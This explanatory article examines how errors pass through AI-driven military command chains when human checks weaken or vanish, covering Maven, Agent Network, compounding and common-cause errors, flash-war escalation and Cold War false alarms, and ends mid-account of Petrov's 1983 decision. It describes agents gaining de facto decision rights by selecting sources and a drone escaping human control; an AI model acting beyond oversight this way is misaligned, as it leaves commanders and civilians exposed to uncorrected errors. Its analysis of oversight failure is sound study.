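# Errors in AI-driven command chains when human checks are removed

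## What is an AI-driven command chain, and what does a human check do in it?

A command chain is the sequence of steps that leads from sensor data to an order, then to the order's execution and the assessment of its result. Armed forces use such chains to carry out what they call command and control. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses the US doctrinal definition of that term, in which a designated commander exercises authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. A chain becomes AI-driven when machine-learning software takes over steps that people used to perform, such as finding vehicles in drone footage, merging reports or ranking targets. Trading firms run similar chains, from market data to an executed order, but there is more evidence on the military ones.

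A human check is a point in the chain where a person has the information, time and authority to stop or correct a step before its effect becomes irreversible. Some checks are formal, like a commander's signature. Many others exist only because someone doing the work by hand may notice that something looks wrong. All of them take time, which commanders want to save. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side gains an advantage. AI shortens the loop, but it also makes errors, and the people who used to catch errors now often have less time or less information, or are no longer in the chain.

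### One target, from detection to assessment

Suppose a drone films a lorry beside a warehouse that may be a missile launcher. The first step is to notice the lorry, which analysts used to do by watching the footage. Now an image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures to sort objects into kinds, scans the video and marks possible targets. The US military's main platform for this is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven's classifiers learned from millions of labelled images. They draw yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones.

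The next step is to identify the target by establishing whether the lorry is a launcher, whose it is, and whether the site still serves a military purpose. This takes data fusion, the merging of reports about one object from different sources. Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Before Maven, staff merged the reports themselves. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalling eight or nine separate systems in which "humans were literally moving detections left and right". Language models, programs that read and write text, are now used too. People familiar with US operations told Lyngaas that AI tools such as Anthropic's model Claude sifted data during the 2026 war with Iran and flagged potential targets for commanders.

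An analyst who believes the lorry is a launcher nominates it, which means adding it to a list of proposed targets. Staff officers used to compile and order such lists. A decision-support system, software that sorts information and recommends actions while a person keeps the formal decision, can now do both. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical example. Agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools, combine intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts. The analyst receives a ranked list that gives a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of collateral damage for each entry.

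The next review covers collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and civilian buildings, and military lawyers advise on whether the attack is lawful. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's sketch, the analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. Then new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position, and the system returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate. A lawyer and the commander weigh the chance of the target escaping against the added danger to civilians. They make that judgment themselves, but the software produced the options and the estimate.

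The commander approves the strike. Stating the US government's public position, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions." A pilot or gunner who could see the target used to provide another check, because they could hold fire if a bus pulled up beside it. That check is missing when a missile flies to stored coordinates or a drone selects its own target.

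The last step is assessment, when the force works out what it hit. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop*, a US National Defense University essay, that forces may view the effects through the same data systems that informed the decision, and so infer the outcome instead of observing it. This concern applies to Maven, where users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes in a single interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. If an old database entry lists the warehouse as an arms depot, the assessment can record a destroyed depot regardless of what was there.

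### False alarms, misses and thresholds

A classifier can make two kinds of error about the lorry. A false positive flags an ordinary lorry as a launcher, and a false negative misses a real launcher. The proportion of flags that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases that are launchers.

In an invented example, software examines 10,000 lorries, of which 100 are launchers. It flags 95 of the launchers, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 lorries, or 495. Of the 590 flagged cases that an officer then opens, only 95, or about 16%, are launchers, even though the software judges 95% of launchers and 95% of ordinary lorries correctly.

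The threshold is the confidence level at which the system flags a vehicle. Suppose engineers raise it, so that the software catches only 80 launchers but flags 1% of the ordinary lorries. Then 80 of its 179 flags are correct, about 45%, and it misses 20 launchers. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so whoever sets it partly decides which mistakes the force will accept, and that person may not be the commander who later approves the strike.

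People who review the flags are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, without enough independent checking. An officer makes this error by trusting a yellow box, or by assuming a building can be attacked because no blue outline appeared. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the danger is greatest when a system combines several analytical steps into one recommendation and operations move fast.

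### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms describe a person's role by its position relative to a loop. A person is in the loop if each action needs their approval, on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can interrupt, and out of the loop if they have no part once the system has started. Annett and Giordano describe people moving through roughly these positions as autonomy grows, first making decisions, then supervising, and finally exerting influence upstream, through design and authorisation.

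The labels are less clear in practice. A Pentagon official told CNN that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. One label also has to cover many steps. Richard and colleagues cite a standard division of automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A force can keep a person in the loop for the decision while software acquires and analyses the information unattended, in which case "human in the loop" does not describe most of the work behind the decision.

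### How a check disappears

The plainest way to lose a check is to abolish it. A force that fields a drone which attacks without approval has removed the approval openly, and lawyers and legislators can argue about it. (The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is one product of that argument, though Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not extend to decision-support software.)

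A human check can also formally remain in place but stop working because the person has too little time or information. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A rough calculation supports this concern. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said Maven can make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war that began in 2003. If 20 people had to review recommendations at Maven's full rate, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

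That figure is a maximum, and the average pace of the Iran war was far below it. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Stanley's total of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A daily total doesn't show how many people looked at each target, or for how long.

The loss of a human check is hardest to see when it happens earlier in the chain, in work that nobody counted as a check. The staff who moved detections between eight or nine systems did tedious clerical work, but each also had a chance to notice that the lorry's coordinates did not match the photograph. They lost that chance when Maven replaced those systems. Tired clerks may have introduced more errors than they caught, but a possible check was removed without anyone deciding whether it was worth keeping. In early 2026, Whitworth said that Maven would go further and, by June, begin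 sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with "no human hands" in its dissemination. The quotations come from a repost on SoylentNews and describe a plan, which is weaker evidence than a running service.

Agents can affect command decisions as early as the information-gathering stage. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that selects its own sources has in effect acquired a decision right, because its selection determines what information commanders have to reason with.

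### What a working check needs

Richard and colleagues warn against assuming that a system has oversight just because an operator is present. A check works only if the person has independent information, time, authority and the willingness to refuse.

Independent information about the lorry is information that does not come through the system that flagged it. Without it, a common-cause error (one fault that affects several steps at once, such as an outdated database) misleads both the software and the reviewer, so their agreement proves very little. Lyngaas writes of the February 2026 strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, that the commander or their advisers have to know where the intelligence comes from, whether or not AI curated it.

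A human checker needs enough time to use the information, and AI reduces that time in two ways. Software produces more cases per hour, so there is less time to check each one. When agents delegate tasks to other agents, a failure reaches the commander's picture of the battlefield sooner, which leaves less time to intervene.

Authority means the power to stop the step. An analyst who doubts that the lorry is a launcher but can only attach a comment to the file is not a check in this sense. A reviewer with information, time and authority may still approve everything, out of automation bias or because superiors count strikes and treat refusals as delay. If a reviewer has never refused anything, the record of approvals can't show whether the system is excellent or the reviewer has stopped checking.

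### How far automation has gone

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, he directs the department to become an "AI-first" force and to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its operators want. He wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute.

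Test and evaluation appears in a list of "blockers" to eliminate. The wording could conceivably refer to obstacles that hinder testing, but the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing among the obstacles. Hegseth orders metrics for speed, usage, mission impact and the objectivity of models, but the unclassified text does not include error rates.

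Those are intentions, but Maven is already fielded, and its use is growing quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the conference Harper covered that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. (Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March, so the two counts probably measure different things.) Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that officials credit Maven with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran war. A licence agreement of 1 October lets every Marine Corps command use it, including the reserves. Poland's defence ministry also intends to buy it, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*.

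Agents already run inside Maven, at least in logistics. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports a November 2026 interview with an official of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. The command used a Palantir product in Maven that coordinates and retrains agents. One of the tools built there gives the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take staff four to five person-hours. These figures come only from that official. If they are right, people no longer spend those hours reading the data.

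Agent Network is at an earlier stage. It is one of seven projects in the January strategy, where Hegseth describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Department of War's June 2026 launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department adds that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises testing "throughout development and fielding". The network launched with three regional commands as partners, but the announcement doesn't say whether any of them yet relies on it in operations. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists military decision-making and predictive targeting as the first uses, and describes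 people as keeping "supervisory roles". That sounds closer to a human on the loop than to the department's assurance that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

The Autonomous Warfare Command is even further off. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star command for drones and other autonomous systems, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later he said that each service would set up a component of it, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the command "remains a concept". Project Agincourt is meant to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. The commander would need Senate confirmation, and some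 of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The project's leaders published a letter on 19 October promising that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems survive, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that they gave no date for the start of operational testing.

Even some of the people who build such systems are unsure what happens to them after fielding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once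 it was deployed. The sample was small, and some of the projects were still at an early stage.

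## How does one wrong output become a wrong action?

A wrong output becomes a wrong action when it gets past every later step in the command chain. Many are stopped because an analyst rejects a bad detection, or a wrongly flagged lorry drives off before anyone decides what to do about it. Several mechanisms can help an error get through, and they need different remedies. A second reviewer, for instance, helps a great deal against random mistakes but does little when a database misleads both reviewers.

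### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose a chain has ten steps, and each does its part correctly 99% of the time. If the steps fail independently and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. For twenty steps, it is about 82%. A buyer whose tests show that each component is 99% reliable can therefore end up with a twenty-step chain that goes wrong somewhere in almost one run in five. Agents make long chains more common because they can turn a question that an analyst used to settle in one sitting into dozens of searches, summaries and delegated subtasks.

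Both assumptions strongly affect the result. If the same difficult 1% of cases, such as vehicles under camouflage nets, causes errors at every step, the errors all occur in the same runs, and the ten-step chain succeeds 99% of the time. If later steps catch half of all mistakes in time to fix them, the uncorrected error rate per step drops to 0.5%, and the chain succeeds in about 95% of runs over ten steps and 90% over twenty.

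Later steps correct errors when they bring in new information and someone can still act on it. A drone operator who looks at the lorry again before the strike may see that it is carrying furniture. A program that turns the earlier report into a slide can't detect this, however reliable it is. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that people exposed several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War by double-checking. They had time because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours.

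Annett and Giordano write that, without continuous validation, the risk from increasingly autonomous systems can compound "rapidly and systemically", but they don't measure this compounding. The percentages here don't either, since they describe an idealised chain.

### Rare targets and false flags

In an invented example, software scans 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 (1%) are real targets. It flags 95% of the real targets (950) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000 objects (990). Of the 1,940 flags, 51% are wrong, even though the software handled 99% of the ordinary objects correctly.

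A human reviewer who stops 80% of the false flags and wrongly vetoes 5% of the true ones would leave about 1,100 flags, of which 198, or 18%, are false. The reviewer would also reject about 48 real targets, on top of the 50 that the software missed.

Real figures of this kind are hard to find. The closest come from the US Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Paul Scharre discusses in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 paper for the Center for a New American Security. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, and Army investigators called that 18% rate unacceptable. But 60 batteries were deployed while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Defense Science Board task force estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the system shot down one friendly aircraft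 per million observations. Both rates describe the same two accidents, so a commander who hears that a system's error rate is tiny needs to ask whether it is measured per engagement or per observation.

### When the checker has the same bad data

The 18% in the invented example holds only if the reviewer can spot any kind of false flag. If half of the false flags (495) instead come from a stale database that the reviewer also relies on, the reviewer can't detect them and passes them all. The reviewer stops 80% of the other 495, which leaves 99. Of the roughly 1,500 flags that pass review, 594 are then false, or 40%. The reviewer is just as careful as before and would still score 80% in a test that used only the other kind of error.

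An obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer as good as the first. The table shows how much that helps with and without the stale data.

| Check (invented example) | False flags left | Real targets left | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 950 | 51% |
| One reviewer | 198 | about 903 | 18% |
| Two reviewers | about 40 | about 857 | 4% |
| One reviewer, stale data | 594 | about 903 | 40% |
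| Two reviewers, stale data | about 515 | about 857 | 38% |

When the data is stale, the second reviewer lowers the share of false flags by only about two percentage points and vetoes another 45 real targets. Updating the database would help far more than adding this reviewer.

This is a common-cause error, or common-mode failure. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. The plant had backup diesel generators in case it lost grid power and 30-foot walls in case of flooding, and it could have survived either problem alone. An earthquake cut the power, and the generators started as planned. Then the tsunami that followed sent waves of more than 40 feet over the walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 generators.

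Software is another shared cause of error, because every copy of a program has the same flaw. A thousand people in the same situation will make different mistakes, and Scharre regards that variety as a protection against mass failure. He therefore wants militaries to consider the damage that identical weapons could do if they all failed together, even if each one fails less often than a person would. His argument is convincing for weapons that identify targets themselves, but weaker for people reading screens, because a thousand analysts who consult the same wrong entry may well make the same mistake.

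### How a guess turns into a finding

A wrong output is less dangerous when it comes with a warning that it may be wrong, but command chains can easily lose the warning. In another invented case, a classifier gives a 60% chance that a lorry is a launcher, and an analyst writes "probable launcher". A language model drops "probable" when it summarises the morning's reports, and the target list has no column for uncertainty, so the commander reads only "launcher".

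Thresholds remove the same information by design. If the system passes everything above 60%, the next program receives an identical "yes" for a 61% case and a 99% case.

The loss gets worse when one sentence combines several guesses. Say there is a 60% chance that the lorry is a launcher, a 70% chance that it belongs to the enemy brigade in the area and an 80% chance that the warehouse is still in use. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 34%. A report that an enemy launcher is parked at an active warehouse is then probably wrong in some respect, even though each part of it is more likely than not to be true.

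Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that an intelligence assessment containing details invented by a language model could feed into a targeting recommendation that someone approves in seconds. She is arguing for binding rules on autonomous weapons and gives no documented case of this, so her warning is best read as a plausible scenario.

Passing the confidence figure along would help, but only if the figure is reliable. The software generates it too, and it can be as wrong as the label. Scharre cites a 2015 study by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which image-recognition networks labeled pictures as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, though people saw only static or wavy lines. Those networks are long out of date, but a force can only learn how reliable a "99%" from its current software is by counting how often such answers are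 right under field conditions.

### Output that returns as input

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its own input, which can amplify or dampen its behaviour. In a command chain, the simplest harmful loop occurs when a system's report returns to it as input and seems to confirm the original.

In the invented example, the software flags 95% of real targets and 1% of ordinary objects, so a flag is 95 times as likely for a real target as for an ordinary object. Before the flag, the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 99. Afterwards they are 95 to 99, a probability of about 49%. Suppose the software stores its flag in a shared database, a second program copies it into a daily summary, and an analyst mistakes the summary for an independent source. If the analyst multiplies the odds by 95 again, they become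 9,025 to 99, or about 99%, even though there has been no new observation of the object.

Agents that choose their own sources could mistake two reports with the same origin for independent evidence more often than people do, particularly if other agents wrote those sources. The remedy is to record where each claim originally came from and to count such reports as one.

Errors can also feed back more slowly through the assessment of results, which Annett and Giordano fear will rest on the same data as the strike. If engineers later train the classifier on a record that wrongly lists a disused warehouse as a destroyed arms depot, it will flag similar warehouses with more confidence, and more strikes on them will be recorded as successes. Annett and Giordano offer no case in which this has happened, but they explain that it could be hard to prevent because checking results in the real world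 uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save, so a force in a hurry is tempted to skip it.

Feedback can also correct a chain. If inspectors visit a sample of the sites and report their findings to the engineers, the same loop reduces the error. Feedback can do this only if it includes an observation from outside the system.

### Speed and volume

A high volume of flags weakens human checks because reviewers have less time for each one. At five minutes per flag, the 1,940 flags in the invented example would take about 162 hours to review, or roughly 20 shifts of eight hours. If only ten people are on duty for one shift, they have about two and a half minutes per flag. If hurrying lowers the share of false flags that reviewers stop from 80% to 40%, 594 get through, as many as with the stale database. More reviewers or fewer flags would solve this problem, but neither would help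 much with bad data.

Hehir notes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the 2026 war with Iran, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against ISIS. The high count doesn't prove that the error rate rose, but even at a constant rate, ten times as many strikes produce ten times as many mistakes. Hehir also treats the Minab school strike as a warning about acting quickly on faulty intelligence, though she acknowledges that it has been blamed mainly on human error.

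Speed also increases the damage a failure does before someone stops it. Scharre calls the total a weapon's damage potential. It depends on how destructive each shot is, how fast and how far the weapon can attack, how much ammunition it carries and how long correction takes. He compares radar-hunting weapons that could in principle share the same targeting software. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has selected. The Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a radar for itself, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could attack one wrong target after another until it ran out. The same misidentification can therefore cause one mistaken strike or many, depending on what the weapon can do next.

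Correction can come too late even when people react within minutes. Hehir mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The Coast Guard had to rescue the tugboat's captain.

### Do more checks make a chain safer?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that organisations could design such failures away. In his theory of normal accidents, serious accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity here means that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next with little slack for anyone to step in. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, though they may be rare.

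His standard example, which Scharre retells, is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for another system covered the light that would have shown this. A pressure-release valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed as well. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and they had no way of knowing which indicators to trust.

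*Machine Failing* (2024) describes a dilemma in Perrow's theory that applies to command. Tightly coupled systems need central authority because small mishaps spread quickly, but complex systems need local authority because only the people close to the problem understand it. A chain that passes a detection to a shooter within seconds is both tightly coupled and complex, and it may leave neither the commander nor the analyst able to intervene.

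The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to accidents with nuclear weapons and their command systems, and questioned the usual response of adding another check. Extra checks can share a fault with existing ones, as with the stale database. They can also make each checker less careful, because everyone expects someone else to catch the error. Two reviewers who each stop 80% of false flags let through only 4%. If each relaxes and stops 55%, they let through about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer alone. The force then pays for a second reviewer without gaining any protection, and probably believes it is safer. Extra safeguards may also encourage commanders to push a system harder, for example by sending it more cases per hour.

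Added checks can still work. In the invented example, the second reviewer was very effective as long as they were attentive and stale data didn't mislead them. Sagan argues that an organisation can't assume either condition holds just because it has added a reviewer.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations offer the main reply to Perrow. They argue that some organisations run complex and dangerous technology very safely because of how they work. These organisations defer to whoever has the relevant expertise, study their failures, and move authority up or down depending on the situation. Studies of the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines found excellent safety records. Experienced front-line operators there can even bypass some bureaucratic procedures when safety requires it.

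Accident records can't easily settle this dispute, since decades of safe operation are compatible with a theory that predicts rare accidents over long periods. For a commander, the accident rate matters more than whether it can reach zero, and the Navy research suggests that good organisation can make it very low. It is less clear that this result carries over to AI targeting. Nuclear crews can learn a fairly stable machine over years, while Hegseth's January strategy calls for new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Targeting crews also face an enemy who is trying to make the system fail.

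*Machine Failing* argues that both schools start too late because they study how a military organisation runs its software after fielding, whereas one study of military aviation mishaps put 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Perrow's theory fits this case badly, because people understood the cause and had a fix. The paper argues that a better culture in the Army wouldn't have prevented the failure, because the gap was between the soldiers and the contractor's developers.

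The paper proposes involving operators from the start and revising the software repeatedly, instead of asking for their opinion at the end. That could favour commercial suppliers, many of whom already work this way. But the paper also notes that feeding operators' experience back into off-the-shelf products may be too expensive, and general-purpose language models are off-the-shelf products.

### When two automated systems face each other

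In the "flash war" argument, an error spreads between opposing automated systems that react to each other faster than people can intervene. In one of the fullest versions, by Altmann and Sauer, two states in a severe crisis deploy swarms of autonomous weapons close together. Each swarm must respond to signs of attack within a split second or risk being destroyed first. A sudden manoeuvre, a malfunction or sun glint mistaken for a rocket flame causes one swarm to evade or fire. The other side's software treats this as an attack and responds, and the exchange escalates before anyone has established that the first signal was false. Neither side could have tested how the two systems would interact, because neither has access to the other's software.

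The evidence comes from commerce. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody had bought the book when one seller eventually stepped in. Almost everyone cites the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts that US stock indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. US regulators traced the start to an automated order that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs then reacted to the sale and drove prices down further.

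Researchers have disputed that account, and in 2015 the US Justice Department indicted a London-based trader for market manipulation. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse. So the crash shows that competing programs can amplify a disturbance within minutes, but not how much of the disturbance they caused.

Writing about "flash war" in *Foreign Policy* (2018), Scharre pointed out that regulators can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no such circuit breakers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes such a war as a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks too quick for people to stop. Grey and Segerie add in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that systems which each pass their tests may still fail catastrophically together. All three works draw on the 2010 stock market flash crash, so their agreement is weaker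 evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

Altmann and Sauer concede that the mechanism doesn't operate against an enemy who lacks such weapons, which excludes many wars. Flight time also limits it. A financial trade takes effect almost instantly, but a drone or missile has to fly to its target, which sometimes gives people time to intervene. Cyberattacks may leave less time because they can spread very quickly. If one accidentally reached a nuclear command network, the victim might mistake it for preparation for a first strike.

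AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would never let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because that would be the most important decision of their lives. It cites a US law that calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is a good reply to anyone who expects automated nuclear launch, but it doesn't address most of Altmann and Sauer's argument, which concerns conventional swarms. The commentary itself expects the first direct clash between opposing military AIs to take place in a live crisis, with miscalculation "almost certain". It also warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut a leader's decision time from 15–30 minutes to under 10.

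Automation might also slow a crisis down. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes both possibilities. Autonomous systems could make a side fear a quick defeat and escalate sooner, but they could also make military communications more resilient and give leaders more time to think. Altmann and Sauer's scenario requires software that is allowed to fire. Software that only detects and reports could give leaders more time to decide, provided its reports are right.

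The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed a military version of the stock-market circuit breaker, which would automatically restrict AI-driven operations once the intensity of a conflict passed a set level. No one can impose a halt on two armies the way an exchange can on all its traders, so each side would have to install its own limit. A side that expected the other to keep firing would have a reason to set its limit very high or not install one.

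That reason may be stronger for a side that stands to lose more by waiting. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation if they are confident they could still retaliate after a first strike. A state that doubts this has more to fear from a pause and is more likely to automate its response.

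## What happened in earlier automated chains when an alarm or identification was false?

Cold War missile-warning systems, which were shaped by fear of a first strike, produced some of the best-documented false alarms. Three more cases come from air defence and finance. Engineers wrote the rules of all this software by hand, so the cases provide little evidence of how often a modern image classifier errs. They are better evidence about human checks, because they show who looked at a false output, what else those people could see and how long they had.

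### NORAD, November 1979

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, ran its computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. They processed data from satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors and from ground radars that track missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes four command posts that shared the results: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and that centre's backup in Maryland.

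On 9 November 1979, screens at U.S. command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The attack was simulated by software used to test NORAD's new computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the simulated data somehow got into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews also went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft.

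The officers could check the screens against the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. Accounts differ on how long this took. Air & Space Forces Magazine says three minutes, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six minutes for satellite data to fail to confirm an attack. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD reached its conclusion eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the alarm was very likely false.

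Robert Gates, a former White House staffer, gives a more dramatic version in his memoirs. He writes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard by phone of 250 missiles and then 2,200, and was a minute from calling Carter when the all-clear came. This account deserves less weight than the military records because it is second-hand and its numbers don't match the 1,400.

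Those records never established the exact cause. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD staff had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to the federal audit *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981). The facility made sense even though the cause was unknown, because simulated missiles can't reach the live screens if nobody runs simulations on the live system.

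### NORAD, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to prove that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty chip in the minicomputer that composed the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter a timeline of the false warnings. On 28 May, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June, it showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display that day, the Pentagon's screen also showed missiles, and soon after, 220 that had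 supposedly already landed. The alert lasted about half an hour.

SAC officers had phoned NORAD almost immediately, and NORAD saw no missiles on its own screen, which received data by a route that bypassed the faulty minicomputer. The separate route helped the officers recognise the error, but it also meant that NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why all the command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false. The sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts' screens did not match. The last two clues were partly luck, because a fault that sent the same believable number to every post would have removed them, leaving only the sensors. Satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four posts, but data from the other radars reached SAC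 and the Pentagon only through NORAD.

NORAD then installed a program to catch the error if it recurred, and ran the system in the same configuration to find the error's source. On 6 June the false missile warnings recurred, the new program failed to stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD later changed the format of its test messages and added a screen showing what it transmitted. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

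The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had "correctly evaluated" the false data. Scott Sagan is less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officials might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Both judgments are reasonable. SAC's first steps were reversible, and the officers had good evidence that the data was wrong, but we can't tell from June 1980 how they would have read the same evidence if they had already expected an attack.

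Journalists also asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own. A US defence official expressed only the hope that the Soviets "have as secure a system as we do".

### Petrov, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. By his later account, he had only minutes to decide what to report. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars did not confirm the launches, so he reported a malfunction. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

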